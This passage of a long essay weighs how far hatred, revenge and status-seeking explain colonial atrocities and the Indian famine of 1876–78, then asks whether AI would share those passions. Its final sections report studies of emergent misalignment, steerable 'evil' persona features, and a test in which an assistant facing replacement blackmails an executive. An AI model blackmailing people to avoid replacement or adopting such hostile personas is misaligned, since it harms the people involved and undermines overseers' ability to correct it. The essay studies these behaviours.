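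The Bihar famine was easier to relieve than the southern one. It affected about 21 million people, against 58 million in the south, and lasted for one bad season instead of two. Ships could also bring rice from Burma to Bengal fairly easily. Temple might not have been able to repeat his success in the Deccan even with unlimited money. But the number of people affected can't explain why he thought a labourer needed a pound and a half of rice with pulses in 1874 and only a pound in 1877, after his instructions about cost had changed.

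### Davis and Roy on the causes

Davis blames the deaths on free-market doctrine and imperial priorities. He points out that while the crops were failing, Lytton was organising an assembly in Delhi, with a week-long feast for 68,000 guests, to proclaim Victoria Empress of India. He calls the relief camps "extermination camps" and describes free-market economics as a mask for genocide.

Davis's language here goes further than his evidence. He shows that officials were willing to let people die, but not that they set out to destroy a people. He also says Temple banned private donations that might interfere with grain prices, yet Digby, the secretary of a relief fund, describes charitable committees at work in Madras that summer and a public appeal to Britain. *Inaccurate Conceptions* (Hall-Matthews, 2008) adds that Davis is wrong to attribute famine policy to Lytton. If so, replacing Lytton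 as viceroy might have changed little.

The economic historian Tirthankar Roy thinks the government could do much less than Davis assumes. His *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?* (2016) describes a state with few local officials and a small income. In 1931, the earliest year he gives, taxes came to about 3% of national income. Revenue officers had no reliable way to measure a harvest, and they often learned of a famine months after it had begun, when they saw emaciated people wandering out of their districts. *Famines in India* (2021) adds that lack of water mattered even more than lack of food in these droughts. Higher castes kept safe wells to themselves, so the poor drank from sources that carried cholera.

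Roy's main argument is that if colonialism had caused the famines, they should have continued until British rule ended in 1947, but they became rare after about 1900. He credits railways, irrigation, disease control and better information with ending them. Statistical work by Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson supports him on the railways. They found that once a line reached a district, a shortage of rain almost never led to famine there.

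This is a good objection to blaming colonial rule as such, but a weaker one to blaming a particular policy, because the same government could change its policy, and later did. Weak administration explains why relief started late and missed remote villages, but not the Temple wage, which officials paid to people standing in front of them, against the advice of their own medical officer. Money was not simply lacking either, since Roy himself says the state spent a great deal on its army. He also accepts that local officials made the Orissa famine worse by persistently refusing to import food.

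Roy argues in *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (Developing Economics, 2023) that nobody can establish whether officials wilfully withheld relief, because historians cannot know what they were thinking. But historians can compare what officials did. In 1874 Temple showed that he knew how to keep people alive and roughly what it cost, but three years later he provided less relief.

### Contempt, doctrine and the budget

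Salisbury reported that some senior civil servants thought it "a mistake to spend so much money to save a lot of black fellows". Temple compared the men on the works to "a school full of refractory children". He wrote that few people would grieve much for the beggars who died, and described their lives as idle and often criminal. These remarks express contempt, but not a wish that Indians should suffer.

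Many officials could have reached the same decisions from doctrine alone. The East India Company had taught its future administrators the economics of Smith and of Thomas Malthus, who believed famine checked overpopulation. An official who accepted Malthus could think relief would only leave more people to starve later. The British had applied much the same ideas to white people during the Irish famine of the 1840s, though they looked down on the Irish too. Charles Trevelyan, who ran the Treasury at the time, said Ireland's greatest evil was the character of its people, not hunger.

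Contempt alone did not produce the Temple wage, because there was no less contempt in 1874, when the government fed people. But it may have influenced how much the government would spend. Salisbury and Lytton feared that generous relief would lead to an Indian Poor Law, a legal right to support like the one paupers in England already had. They had a real financial reason to refuse, since India had 250 million people and little revenue. But Temple nearly lost his career for spending too much on saving Indians, while cutting their rations did him no such harm, and he became governor of Bombay in the spring of 1877, during the famine. It is hard to imagine British politicians tolerating such cuts if the people starving had been English.

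### The Famine Commission and the Famine Codes

After the famine the government appointed a commission, which reported in 1880. It called relief "a paramount duty of the State" and recommended written rules, the Famine Codes, so that officials would not have to improvise. Each province adopted its own version. Officials had to watch for signs of distress, declare a famine when they found them, open public works near people's homes for anyone who wanted a job, and give free relief to those who could not work.

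The commissioners left the grain trade alone, disapproved of the expense in Bihar, and worried that relief during famines would lead the poor to expect it at all times. Dreze finds their motives hard to determine, but suggests concern for the victims, fear of unrest, lost revenue and British public opinion as possible ones. Hall-Matthews gives some of the credit to arguments based on numbers. Cornish's figures on rations and deaths were harder to dismiss than attacks on free-market doctrine, which had no effect, and Indian newspapers used official statistics to hold the government to account.

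For sixteen years after 1880, officials largely prevented local crop failures from turning into famines. Then the whole country had terrible harvests in 1896–97 and 1899–1900, and millions died. Dreze attributes this partly to epidemics, partly to very low relief wages, and partly to the government's refusal to import grain or stop exports even when India as a whole may have been short of food. In *Famine Relief and Popular Action During Late Nineteenth Century*, Shahid (2026) writes that the minimum wage in 1896–97 still rested on "arbitrary and racist conceptions" of what Indians needed to eat. Labourers who failed to finish their tasks could receive about half the full ration.

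However, officials did learn to make relief less harsh, even though the British still ruled India and their beliefs about free trade had hardly changed. The commission of 1880 advised against the distance test, and two later commissions rejected it outright. According to Hansard (1900), the minister for India told parliament in May 1900 that an adult on relief earned enough to buy 1½ to 2½ pounds of grain a day. Even the lower figure was 50% more than Temple's one pound.

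### How neglect differs from malice

Neglect can kill as many people as malice, or more. Even the lowest estimate of deaths for 1876–1878 is dozens of times the number who died in the Herero war and the German camps, and among the cases considered so far, only the Congo may have killed as many people. The victims of the famine also could not save themselves by surrendering or becoming less threatening, because nobody was fighting them or felt threatened by them.

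But neglect is easier to stop. In British India the government provided about 700 million daily rations or wages during the famine. Adding half a pound of grain to each would have taken about 156,000 tons, roughly half of the wheat that merchants exported in 1877–78. Feeding the people whom officials turned away would have cost more, and the effort in Bihar had been expensive. Even so, a government that put a modest value on its subjects' lives would have found much of this worth paying for, though one that gave those lives no weight had no reason to pay for any of it.

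Cornish's reports of deaths could embarrass indifferent officials, and eventually helped to change the rules. A ruler who wanted the people dead would have welcomed the same reports. Estorff's pleas for the Herero, for example, did not move Trotha. An indifferent ruler may give way to a critical newspaper, a fall in revenue or a minister with a bad conscience, without coming to love his subjects.

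An official may also ignore the rules for relief. During the Bengal famine of 1943, officials deliberately ignored the Famine Codes for political reasons, and Drèze thinks this may account for a large part of the deaths.

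## How much of the violence malice explains

The table applies the counterfactual test to each colonial case separately, because in a combined death toll the Indian famine and the Congo would outweigh the rest and make malice look unimportant. It gives the main motives, what the perpetrators gained, and what would probably have changed if none of them had felt hatred, wanted revenge or competed for status. The last column rates confidence in that judgement.

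| Case | Main motives | What the perpetrators gained | Without hatred, revenge or status-seeking | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herero war, 1904 | Victory at first, then also hatred, fear of disgrace and a wish to please the Kaiser | Control of the centre of the colony, at the cost of most of its labour and cattle | War and the first pursuit still happen, but the army probably accepts surrenders by the autumn | Fair |
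| German prison camps, 1905–1908 | Labour, security, economy | Cheap workers for railways and harbours | Most of the deaths still happen, though the Witbooi might have gone home | Fairly high |
| Tasmania, 1824–1832 | Land, fear, revenge, the abduction of women | Pasture | War still happens, perhaps later and with fewer raids on camps | Fair, because the killers hid what they did |
| Amritsar, the shooting | Deterrence, fear of revolt, pride | A quiet city, but lasting damage to British rule | Troops might still shoot, but probably give a warning and stop sooner | Low |
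| Amritsar, the crawling order | Revenge | Nothing of practical use | No such order | High |
| Banda Islands, 1621 | Monopoly | Sole control of nutmeg | Conquest still happens, perhaps with less torture | Fairly high |
| Congo Free State | Profit | Rubber, dividends and bonuses | Quotas, hostages and flogging continue | High for the system, low for single acts |
| Putumayo | Commissions, fear, racial fantasy | Rubber, at the cost of the workforce | Forced labour continues, but killing for amusement stops | Low |
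| India, 1876–1878 | Economy, free-trade doctrine | Money for other purposes | Little changes, though Temple might be less strict | Fairly high |

Most of these conflicts began because the colonisers wanted land, labour, a monopoly or safety from revolt. Malice usually came later. It often determined when people attacked, as in the raids that followed a colonist's death in Tasmania, and it produced humiliations that served no other purpose, such as the crawling order. It also affected how far the killing went. This matters because an army that refuses to take prisoners may destroy a people it could merely have defeated.

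The rows for the camps and the famine change so little partly because the test leaves contempt in place. Contempt gives a person no reason to harm others, but it makes their deaths seem unimportant. If the officials at Lüderitz or in Madras had also lost their contempt and felt some sympathy, many more of the victims might have lived.

The cases differ most in whether the perpetrators needed the people they were hurting. Coen could replace the Bandanese, while the rubber companies could not replace the Congolese and tried to keep them in their villages. Status-seeking had no consistent effect. It probably made Trotha harsher, but it gave Solf a reason to protect the Samoans. Samoa is not in the table because there was so little killing there to explain.

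### The Herero deaths in two phases

The Herero war is the only large case in which malice might account for most of the deaths, so its death toll is worth estimating. Published estimates run from just over 10,000 to 100,000, according to Jonas Kreienbaum's survey of the research in the volume by Eckl and colleagues. Eckl thinks no serious figure is possible, but the population figures fit a total of between 40,000 and 64,000 better than either extreme. The figure of 40,000 follows from the missionary's estimate of the pre-war population, and 64,000 follows from Gewald's view that 80% of the Herero died, assuming a pre-war population of 80,000.

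Of the army's 7,682 camp deaths, roughly 6,000 were Herero if about 2,000 were Nama, and the census of 1911 allows for as many as 10,000. Pairing the low total with the high camp figure, and the high total with the low one, gives the widest range:

| | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|
| All Herero deaths | 40,000 | 64,000 |
| Deaths in the camps | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Deaths in the fighting, the pursuit and the desert | 30,000 | 58,000 |
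| Share who died outside the camps | 75% | 91% |

The number of prisoners provides a rough check on the table's estimates. The Germans captured or collected about 24,800 Herero. Assuming another 3,000 escaped abroad, about 27,000 must have died before reaching a camp if the prewar population was 55,000, or about 52,000 if it was 80,000. These figures are slightly lower than the table's, but close enough to suggest that the desert phase killed at least three times as many Herero as the camps did.

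It took very little malice to cause the camp deaths. Some historians disagree, including David Olusoga and Casper Erichsen, who have called Shark Island the first death camp. Kreienbaum thinks the government set up the camps as a deliberate break with Trotha's policy, and he attributes the deaths to supply problems, ignorance about scurvy and racist indifference. He may be too lenient in calling the deaths unintended, given how the officials behaved once they knew about them, but indifference would have been enough to cause them.

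The desert phase is harder to assess because historians disagree about when the extermination began. Hull puts it in mid-September 1904, when the pursuing troops were running out of food and water and Trotha had women and children driven from the waterholes. Häussler puts it in October, when Trotha could see that the Herero were dying in the desert and still kept to his policy. People who died of thirst in August were fleeing a pursuit that any officer bent on victory might have ordered.

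Nobody recorded the deaths by month. If a third of those outside the camps happened after the point when an officer who wanted only victory would have let the Herero surrender, Trotha's malice and desire for status would account for 25 to 30% of all Herero deaths. If two-thirds did, those motives would account for 50 to 61%. Better evidence about motives would do little to narrow the range from 25 to 61% without better evidence about when people died.

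Even the later deaths may have had a practical cause. The historian Susanne Kuß argues that Trotha feared losing face, but also that his supplies were so short that prisoners looked like "highly superfluous food competitors". The shortage might explain why German officers were slow to accept surrenders in September, but not why Trotha told his troops to shoot unarmed men anywhere in the colony, or why he was still refusing to negotiate in December.

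Steinmetz, as Kreienbaum quotes him, called Trotha's turn to genocide "multiply overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. The first table partly allows for this by removing hatred, revenge and status-seeking together. But if the food shortage was also reason enough, Trotha might have let the Herero die even without those motives.

Some soldiers killed in a way that shortages cannot explain. Jan Kubas, a Griqua who accompanied the German troops, said he had seen them bayonet women and children who lay exhausted by the roadside. PBS's *Worse Than War* quotes his account, which comes from the British report of 1918 and so should be read with some caution. If it is accurate, these soldiers killed people who could neither fight nor run away, and hatred is a more likely motive than security.

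### Convenience, security and land

In *Why Not Kill Them All?* (Princeton University Press, 2006), the historical sociologist Daniel Chirot and the psychologist Clark McCauley think perpetrators of genocide have reasons, and reject the idea that genocide is the work of abnormal minds. Howard Adelman's review, *Dark Impulses or Rational Calculation?*, lists four reasons: convenience, revenge, fear that an enemy who survives will retaliate, and fear that the victims will pollute or infect the group from within. Chirot and McCauley class the killing of the Herero as a mixture of the first three, without the fear of pollution that they associate with talk of the victims as bacilli.

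That classification seems to list the right motives, but it doesn't rank them, and they mattered at different times. Taking Herero land was convenient throughout, but by October the colony no longer had to kill anyone to get it. Chirot and McCauley also argue that hatred explains what leaders do better than what their followers do. That fits Trotha, but not the ordinary soldiers in the pursuit, who needed little encouragement to be bitter.

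Adelman, a hostile reviewer, complains that Chirot and McCauley put very different events under one label and never show how people move from disliking a group to wanting it dead. His first complaint also applies to some extent to any comparison of a famine with a massacre, which is a reason to trust the separate rows of the first table more than any total of them.

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino gives even less weight to popular hatred. In *Final Solutions* (2004) he treats mass killing as a strategy that leaders adopt when they think other ways of reaching an important goal have failed or will fail. The leaders need a fairly small number of people to carry it out and a public that does nothing to stop them. He points out that deep divisions between groups are common and mass killing is rare, so the divisions cannot be what sets it off.

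Coen fits this description well, since he turned to conquest after a decade of broken treaties. The Tasmanian frontier fits it badly, because small parties did most of the killing there without a leader's plan. The German public also played an active part. Newspapers demanded a war of annihilation in the spring of 1904, and the pressure helped to remove the governor who wanted to negotiate. Even where Valentino is right that ordinary people's feelings mattered little, the leader's own may have mattered a great deal, since Estorff faced the same situation as Trotha and chose a different strategy.

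Dirk Moses argues in *The Problems of Genocide* (2021) that governments destroy civilians mainly to achieve "permanent security", or safety from future threats as well as present ones. He took the phrase from Otto Ohlendorf, an SS commander who used it at his Nuremberg trial to justify killing children. No people can prove that its children will never rebel, so a government with this aim can always find a reason to go on killing, even without hatred. Coen reasoned this way about the Bandanese, as did settlers who expected Aboriginal attacks to continue until nobody was left to make them.

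Moses's theory does not explain the rubber quotas, and it explains little about the famine. It also leaves more room for hatred than it first appears to, because someone has to decide which people are a permanent threat, and hatred can influence that decision. Moses himself describes the search for permanent security as paranoid. A ruler who hated nobody might still want to be perfectly safe, but he would have less reason to exaggerate the danger from a few thousand starving people in a desert.

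Patrick Wolfe, a historian of settler colonialism, argues in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that the main cause of the violence is land, with race as the justification. In his view, settlers come to stay, so the people already living on the land are in their way for as long as they exist as a separate people. Settler colonialism therefore "destroys to replace". He counts killing, expulsion, the removal of children and forced assimilation among its methods.

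Tasmania fits Wolfe's theory closely. Colonists took Aboriginal people's grassland and children, and the government then exiled the survivors to an island to be "civilised". The Congo does not fit, as Wolfe would expect, because the companies there wanted workers. South West Africa falls in between, because its settlers wanted both Herero land and labour. The theory explains why settlers wanted the people on the land gone, but it explains much less about why those people were sent to reservations, exiled or killed. Malice could have made the most difference in that choice.

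### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Valentino, Moses and Wolfe write mostly about purposes, and a purpose does not explain why perpetrators feel so little restraint in pursuing it. Psychologists usually explain this by dehumanisation, the failure to see other people as fully human. In the standard theory, most people feel bad about hurting a fellow human, and dehumanising the victim removes this inhibition.

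Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tested whether that applies to every kind of harm. They defined dehumanisation narrowly, as not recognising that someone can think, plan, feel pain, or experience emotions such as love and anger. They compared harm done for gain with harm done because the perpetrator believes the victim deserves it, which they call moral violence. Revenge is usually moral violence in this sense, even when it is wrong. They ran five experiments, all online and with American participants.

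In their first experiment, 187 people rated either two practices that harm others for a benefit (buying goods from sweatshops and experimenting on animals) or two that many see as deserved (executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers). People who attributed less of a mind to sweatshop workers and animals approved more of using them, with a correlation of −0.39. For murderers and enemy soldiers, the correlation was −0.01. The next experiment, with 101 people, used drone strikes for both kinds of harm. Approval was higher among people who saw less humanity in the Iraqi civilians the strikes would accidentally kill (−0.34), but was not significantly related to how much humanity people saw in the terrorists (0.11).

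These correlations don't show what causes what, so in the third experiment Rai and his colleagues varied the description of the victim. They asked 363 people to imagine breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a man, while others read that he was called John, was 29, and was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to hurt him for money was 4.64 with the bare description and 3.90 with the detailed one. When the reason was punishment, the averages were 4.04 and 4.13, which is no real difference.

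The last two experiments reversed the order. Participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 then rated him as less human than those who had not imagined hurting him (3.91 against 4.46 on a five-point scale). Imagining the same act as punishment for an evil stranger did not lower his rating. When the stranger was asleep, and so already seemed to have less of a mind, participants who imagined punishing him rated him as more human (3.60 against 2.98). Rai and colleagues suggest, as Aristotle did about Odysseus and the Cyclops, that people who want to punish need a victim who can understand what is happening to him.

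The evidence is good but not overwhelming. In the thumb experiment, the difference between the two kinds of motive was only marginally significant (p = 0.086), and giving a man a name and a personality may do more than make him seem human. Pricking an imaginary finger is also very different from committing a massacre. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) retested one result from the paper with 855 people, compared with 182 in the original. FORRT's online record of replications, *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, lists the attempt as successful. Only 54% of the 26 studies in the 2024 project passed, so the success counts in the paper's favour, but it confirms only one result from the five experiments.

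If Rai and his colleagues are right, contempt makes people readier to hurt others for a benefit but gives them no reason to do so without one. Vengeful people, by contrast, want to hurt someone in particular and pay close attention to what he thinks and feels. Dyer made Indians crawl at the very spot where Sherwood fell, while the sentries in the Congo wanted rubber and would have had no use for such a ceremony unless it brought in more.

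Indifference resembles contempt in this respect. In terms of the weights on another's welfare, making the stranger less human moved participants from a positive weight towards zero, which is where an indifferent agent starts. The thumb experiment also shows how willing gain alone can make people to cause harm. Even people who had read about John gave an average answer near the middle of the scale when they imagined $2 million. Removing their sympathy made them more willing still.

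### Whether perpetrators doubt that their victims are human

Some critics think that dehumanisation explains much less about cruelty than psychologists have claimed. The philosopher Kate Manne argued in *Humanism: A Critique* (2016) that people who humiliate, rape or torture others behave as if they know their victims are human. A show trial, for example, would make no sense if the accused were seen as an animal. Her examples include a man who shot several people in California in 2014. He said he was punishing women for preferring other men, and he was enraged because he saw that they could choose.

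The psychologist Harriet Over argued in 2021 that perpetrators who call their victims vermin also call them traitors and criminals, which only humans can be. On this view, people use animal names to express intense dislike or to degrade someone. Brennan et al. (2024) found support for this among people judging criminals. Whether participants thought criminals had good qualities explained their wish to punish better than whether they thought criminals had human qualities.

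Colonial officials often talked as Over describes. Trotha's proclamation accused the Herero of murder, robbery and mutilating the wounded, and O'Dwyer said that Amritsar as a whole had committed murder and rebellion. Both men assumed that the people they accused could have acted otherwise. Temple, by contrast, called the starving idle and childish, and wrote that few would mourn them. Officials tended to accuse people when they wanted to punish them and to belittle them when they wanted to spend less on them, which is roughly what the experiments would predict.

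But the critics' view is disputed. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, combined earlier studies with about 128,000 participants to test whether dehumanisation is distinct from dislike. When both were included in the same analysis, dehumanisation still predicted support for violence (a standardised effect of 0.30), while dislike hardly did (0.04). Because most of the earlier studies had measured dislike crudely, the researchers also surveyed 3,773 people in the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Israel, India and the Palestinian diaspora, and asked about hatred, anger and disgust as well. Dehumanisation predicted support for violence in all seven samples.

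Landry and colleagues also asked people who had rated the other side's humanity low whether they meant it literally. Of 1,180 such people, 59% said they did. In an experiment with 753 Americans, an article and a video about Russian soldiers who regretted the invasion of Ukraine reduced support for committing war crimes against them by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale. The same material also made participants dislike the soldiers less, so the researchers had to separate the two effects statistically. They concede that this cannot establish which change came first.

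These results are awkward for Rai and his colleagues, because many of the people in the surveys surely thought the enemy deserved to suffer. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* (Bastian, Denson and Haslam, 2013) had likewise found that people who dehumanised offenders wanted harsher sentences, whether or not they were outraged. By contrast, *Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants*, a study of American attitudes, found that people who thought immigrants deserved to suffer rated them as more human than did people who called them less than human.

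Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Rai and his colleagues asked whether the victims had minds, while Landry and his colleagues mainly had people rank them on a picture of human evolution, from an ape-like ancestor to an upright man. Someone can believe that a person feels pain and makes plans and still rank him near the bottom. Colonial contempt was mostly like this. Settlers who despised Africans never doubted that they could plot, resent an insult or feel a whip, so their contempt could turn into revenge after an uprising, as it did in January 1904. It is therefore safer to conclude that people take revenge only on those they believe have minds than to conclude that contempt prevents revenge.

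Nearly all of this research concerns what people say they would support. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda, notes that little evidence connects dehumanisation to actual mass killing. The colonial record can supply some of that evidence, but mainly in the words of men such as Trotha and Temple, who had their own reasons for describing their victims as they did.

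## Whether an AI would lack hatred, vengefulness and status-seeking

The objection to the colonial comparison depends on an AI having none of the passions that led Trotha to turn away surrendering Herero and Dyer to make people crawl. No superintelligence exists yet, so nobody can examine its motives. But a general argument about where such passions come from bears on the question, as do a growing number of experiments and incidents involving present-day AI systems.

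### The argument from evolution

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people who fear enslavement by machines confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. Human intelligence came from natural selection, which is competitive, so in people it "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". Pinker thinks a machine designed by engineers would not have such goals unless somebody put them there.

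The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made the same case in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others but do not make it want to. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so in their view these systems have no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people give them.

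The argument is convincing about hatred and glory, since being able to plan a railway doesn't require wanting anyone to suffer. It is weaker on the other motives. Pinker counts amassing resources among the evolved goals, but resources help with almost any goal, so an AI could want them without an instinct for them. It could also want to survive without an instinct for survival, because it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. In Hobbes's terms, the argument rules out glory but not competition or most of diffidence.

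It also shows only that an AI need not be malicious. An AI that never evolved could still learn hostility from human writing, retaliate because retaliation works, or come to care about rank by competing with other AIs.

### Hostility learned from human text

A large language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, using a huge body of writing, most of it by people. Evolution gave people passions such as fury and jealousy, and people wrote about them. To predict what a furious customer or a jealous general will say next, the model needs some internal representation of those passions. Its developers then train it to act as a helpful assistant.

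In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment that *Nature* later published. They fine-tuned language models, which means they trained finished models further, on some 6,000 requests for computer code answered with code that had undisclosed security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even advocated enslaving humans. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. Secure code did not have this effect, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, and neither did insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. The flaws themselves were therefore not the cause, and the models seem to have learned what kind of assistant would hide a flaw from its user, then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

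Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the effect well beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned the model GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and counterfeiting. The researchers got similar results from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer, by giving high scores to wrong answers. Because a score carries much less information than a written example, they infer that the model already contained some representation of a malicious character, which training could easily bring out.

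They then broke GPT-4o's internal activity into millions of features, each roughly corresponding to a concept. One feature, named "toxic persona", controlled the effect most strongly. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. References to playing a "bad boy persona" also appeared in some models' written reasoning.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of such characters in four smaller models. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of test questions, compared with less than 0.5% after harmless training in the same fields. Strengthening one feature in the largest model raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%, while randomly chosen features had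 almost no effect. One feature produced lines such as "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Weakening another, labelled "AI Colonization Briefing", made misaligned versions of its model behave much better.

Vetter and his colleagues searched a million web pages for the text that activated these features most. They found fictional villains, accounts of coercive control and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. So the "alpha-male psychology" that Pinker accuses people of projecting onto machines is in the text the machines learn from. But models fine-tuned on those human-written pages did not reliably become misaligned. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that another AI had written on the same themes produced misalignment rates of up to about 10%. Apparently, training on text about villains is not enough, and something in the later training has to connect the villain with the assistant's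 role.

### How much of this is malice

The published misalignment rates include answers that show no malice. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows a wish to harm or control humans, but also if it promotes something illegal or unethical, and a suggestion to rob a bank expresses no hatred of anyone. The rates also vary with the scoring method. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different automated judges and cut-off rules, and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they fine-tuned a model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art, 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. Some of the effect may therefore come from any unusual training that disturbs a model's earlier safety training. They accept that the behaviour is real but warn against treating it as proof of a motive, because role-play or a reaction to surface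 cues could produce the same words.

The models' hostility is also easier to remove than hatred usually is. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code with about 200 examples of good answers. These tests don't show whether a model would accept a loss to hurt someone, as a malicious person would. The hostility looks more like role-play than a grudge, but an AI playing a tyrant while controlling a police force could still harm people as a tyrant would.

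Researchers can also deliberately make a model act maliciously. In 2025 a group at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced "persona vectors". They compared a model's internal activity when it was told to show a trait with its activity when it was told to avoid it. The difference gives a direction in which they can push the model's activity to strengthen or weaken the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a study of this kind of steering, defines the trait "evil" as seeking to make humans suffer "out of malice and hatred". This is malice in the strict sense, so language models evidently contain a usable representation of it. But a model could represent malice without being malicious, and its behaviour under steering is no evidence of how it behaves without steering.

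### Emotion concepts in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic study, tested whether something like emotion affects what a model does in its ordinary role. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity for each emotion and subtracted the average over all of them, which gave a vector for each emotion, such as anger or calm.

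These vectors also became active outside fiction. Activation of the anger vector rose when a user asked how to increase spending by young, low-income players of a mobile game with gambling-like features, and fell again after Claude refused.

The researchers then strengthened or weakened the vectors during a blackmail test. In the test, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. The table shows the share of runs in which the assistant blackmailed the executive.

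| Change to the model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

A little anger raised the blackmail rate, but a lot of anger lowered it. When very angry, the model told the whole company about the affair, which hurt the executive but left the model with nothing to threaten. Revenge affects people in a similar way. The model also blackmailed more often when the researchers reduced its nervousness, and it then justified itself confidently, with few moral doubts. This result counts against the hope that an AI without fear would be gentler, since at least in this test, something like nervousness held the model back.

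The blackmail had little to do with hatred. The assistant was trying to avoid replacement, the executive was in the way, and desperation made it more likely to use what it knew. Hobbes would have called the motive diffidence. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that Claude feels anything. They also did not find the kind of lasting emotional state that a grudge requires, because the vectors follow whichever emotion matters to the passage at hand. But a model can refer back to earlier parts of a conversation, and many AI agents keep written notes between sessions, so a grievance could persist in the record even if no feeling did.

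Anthropic believes the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on its own survival, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company also says that newer models no longer blackmail people. If both statements are right, AI can pick up hostile behaviour from human writing, which supports the objection to Pinker, but developers can train at least some of it away.

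### Retaliation without anger

People usually take revenge because they are angry, but revenge can also serve their interests. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why threats are hard to make credible. Once the damage is done, punishing the offender leaves the punisher worse off and repairs nothing, so a sensible person would let it go, and the offender knows this. Someone who can bind himself in advance to carry out the threat can make it credible.

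Another economist, Robert Frank, argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that anger binds people in this way. He imagines a man with a $200 briefcase who would lose $300 in earnings by taking a thief to court. A thief who expects the man to avoid that loss can easily steal the briefcase. But if the thief knows that the man would be angry enough to go to court whatever it costs, he leaves the briefcase alone, and the man never loses the $300.

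The same logic applies to a ruler. Suppose the ruler's subjects can cut a power line it depends on. If they cut it, they gain 2 and the ruler loses 5. The ruler can then punish them, in which case they lose 6 and the ruler loses 1 more.

| Outcome | Subjects | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| The subjects leave the line alone | 0 | 0 |
| They cut it and the ruler does nothing | +2 | −5 |
| They cut it and the ruler punishes them | −4 | −6 |

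A ruler who decides whether to punish only after the line is cut prefers −5 to −6 and does nothing. The subjects foresee this and cut the line. If they know that the ruler will punish them even at a loss, they expect −4 from cutting the line and 0 from leaving it alone, so they leave it alone and the ruler gets 0 instead of −5. The commitment can leave the ruler better off even when deterrence sometimes fails. If the subjects cut the line anyway with probability *p*, the committed ruler loses 6*p* on average, which is less than 5 as long as *p* is below about 83%.

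This game works the same way whatever the ruler feels. People may need anger to carry out a threat, because a calm person would reconsider, but an AI could follow a fixed rule and let others inspect its code. It could also punish because it expected to deal with the same people again and wanted them to believe its next threat. Such an AI would act vengefully without malice. But unlike a person in a rage, it would have no reason to punish in secret, or to continue once punishment stopped deterring people.

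Language models show some behaviour of this kind in experiments, but their motives are hard to determine. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each chose a quantity, and each earned less as the other's quantity rose. Their combined earnings were highest when each chose 3.75. When the experimenters made one agent jump to 5.625, the other raised its quantity to 5.0. It returned to 3.75 after the first agent "apologised" by dropping to 2.5, a pattern the paper calls tit-for-tat.

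These results are only weak evidence that the agent wanted to punish. The most profitable response to a quantity of 5.625 was about 4.7, and choosing 5.0 instead reduced the agent's profit by less than half a per cent. Both sides would also settle on 5.0 if neither cooperated, so the agent may have just stopped cooperating. Its forgiveness is more striking, because it could have earned more by exploiting the apology.

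*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes agents that punished others without a grievance. The agents contributed to a common pool and could then pay to fine each other. Some of the smaller models fined the most generous contributors. People occasionally do this too, usually to get back at those who have fined them, but the models did it in the first round, before anyone had done anything to them. Their fines looked like spite but were closer to a reflex. A larger model tended to fine those who gave little.

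### How training could produce spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how AI could cause suffering on a very large scale, has asked whether an AI might come to want to harm others as an end in itself. One worry is that if punishing others helps an AI succeed during training, the AI may come to value punishment in itself instead of working out each time whether it is worthwhile. Frank's account of human anger is similar, in that people evolved to get angry rather than to reason about deterrence.

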